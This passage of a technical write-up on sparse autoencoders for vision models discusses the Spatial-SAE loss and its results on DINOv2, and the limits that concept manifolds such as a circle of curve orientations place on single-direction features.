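Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the coefficients of patch $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$, for content that extends over several patches, and a local part $r_i$, for edges and small objects. The loss gains the term

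$$\frac{\mu}{2} \Big[ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \|s_i - s_j\|^2 + \kappa \sum_i \|r_i\|^2 - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \|r_i - r_j\|^2 \Big] ,$$

where the double sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair, and $\kappa$ is large enough to keep the local part of the term from going below zero. The first sum penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part. If two neighbouring patches with $w_{ij} = 1$ use the same smooth grass feature at strength 1, they add nothing to it. If each uses a different one, they add $\mu$ to the loss. For the local part, the preference is reversed, and neighbours that differ cost less.

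On synthetic images with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in nearly every run with three sparsity rules (TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and in about 86% of runs with a fourth, ReLU. Its reconstructions were better in every run with JumpReLU and worse in every run with the other three rules. The images combined smooth regions with small spots, which suits the method, although the researchers didn't generate them from its exact assumptions.

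On DINOv2, features were compared with the labelled regions of ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people outlined every object and surface. For TopK, the $F_1$ of the best feature for each class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's. A score for how consistently the features follow region boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Ratings by a language model, which was not told which SAE had produced each map, also improved for all four sparsity rules.

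Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the loss favours continuous maps and outlined regions are mostly continuous. Smoothing an ordinary SAE's maps after training would show how much the new features themselves contribute.

Explained variance was lower than for the ordinary SAE, by 0.11 in the slowly varying part of the activations and by 0.37 in the part that changes from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues describe what is lost as detail that doesn't carry concepts. That may be true of grass and ceilings, but a bird's eye or the tip of its bill can fit inside a single patch, and a researcher who studies bird species would want to keep those details.

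The encoder computes a patch's smooth coefficients from its neighbours alone, which also complicates edits. A small stone surrounded by grass may therefore get a grass coefficient that other features have to cancel. Ablating the grass feature would then subtract it from the stone's patch too.

### Concepts that are not single directions

All these problems rest on the assumption that there is a correct direction to find, but some concepts may instead fill a curve or a subspace. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) ask whether SAEs capture such concept manifolds, and Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues (2025) study how an SAE's design builds in assumptions about the geometry of concepts.

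Curve orientation, which InceptionV1 spreads over families of curve detectors, illustrates how dictionary size and sparsity can change the features found. If a layer stores the angle $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the orientations form a circle. An SAE with one active feature per picture has to cover this circle with separate directions. Twelve directions, 30 degrees apart, reproduce about 98% of the squared length on average, and 24 reproduce over 99%. With two active features, four directions at right angles reproduce every orientation exactly. Dictionary size and L0 therefore determine the number of orientation features, since the circle has no natural division into a particular number of directions.

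The seed determines where the features point, because rotating the whole set works equally well. If two runs each learn twelve features and one set is 15 degrees ahead of the other, every feature has a match with a cosine of 0.97. But the matched features fire together on only half of their orientations, so the cosine of their coefficients is about 0.5. By the formula for the edited layer, their error is about 1.03, so ablating one has a very different effect from ablating the other.

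*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves a limit on which concepts a group of ReLU features can separate. Each feature is on for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features are all on is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Requiring several features to be on together can therefore separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region around the concept's activations contains no other activations.

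No single ReLU feature can exactly detect "a curve of any orientation" if the orientations form a circle and pictures without a curve lie at its centre. A ReLU feature is active over a convex region, and any convex region that contains the circle also contains its centre. Requiring several features to be on together doesn't help, because the region where they are all on is also convex. Detecting the concept requires at least three features and a rule that accepts a picture when any one of them is on. TopK features are less restricted, because whether each one is on also depends on which others score higher, so their regions needn't be convex.

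A researcher who ranks features one at a time for "curve" would therefore find one that covers a narrow range of orientations. Ablating it would leave most curves unaffected, and because each feature scores low, the researcher could conclude that the layer has no curve concept. Removing the whole concept requires projecting out the plane that contains the circle, which also removes anything else the layer stores there. This plane may also be easier to find again with a different seed than the features inside it, since Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) report that subspaces recur across seeds where single SAE features do not.
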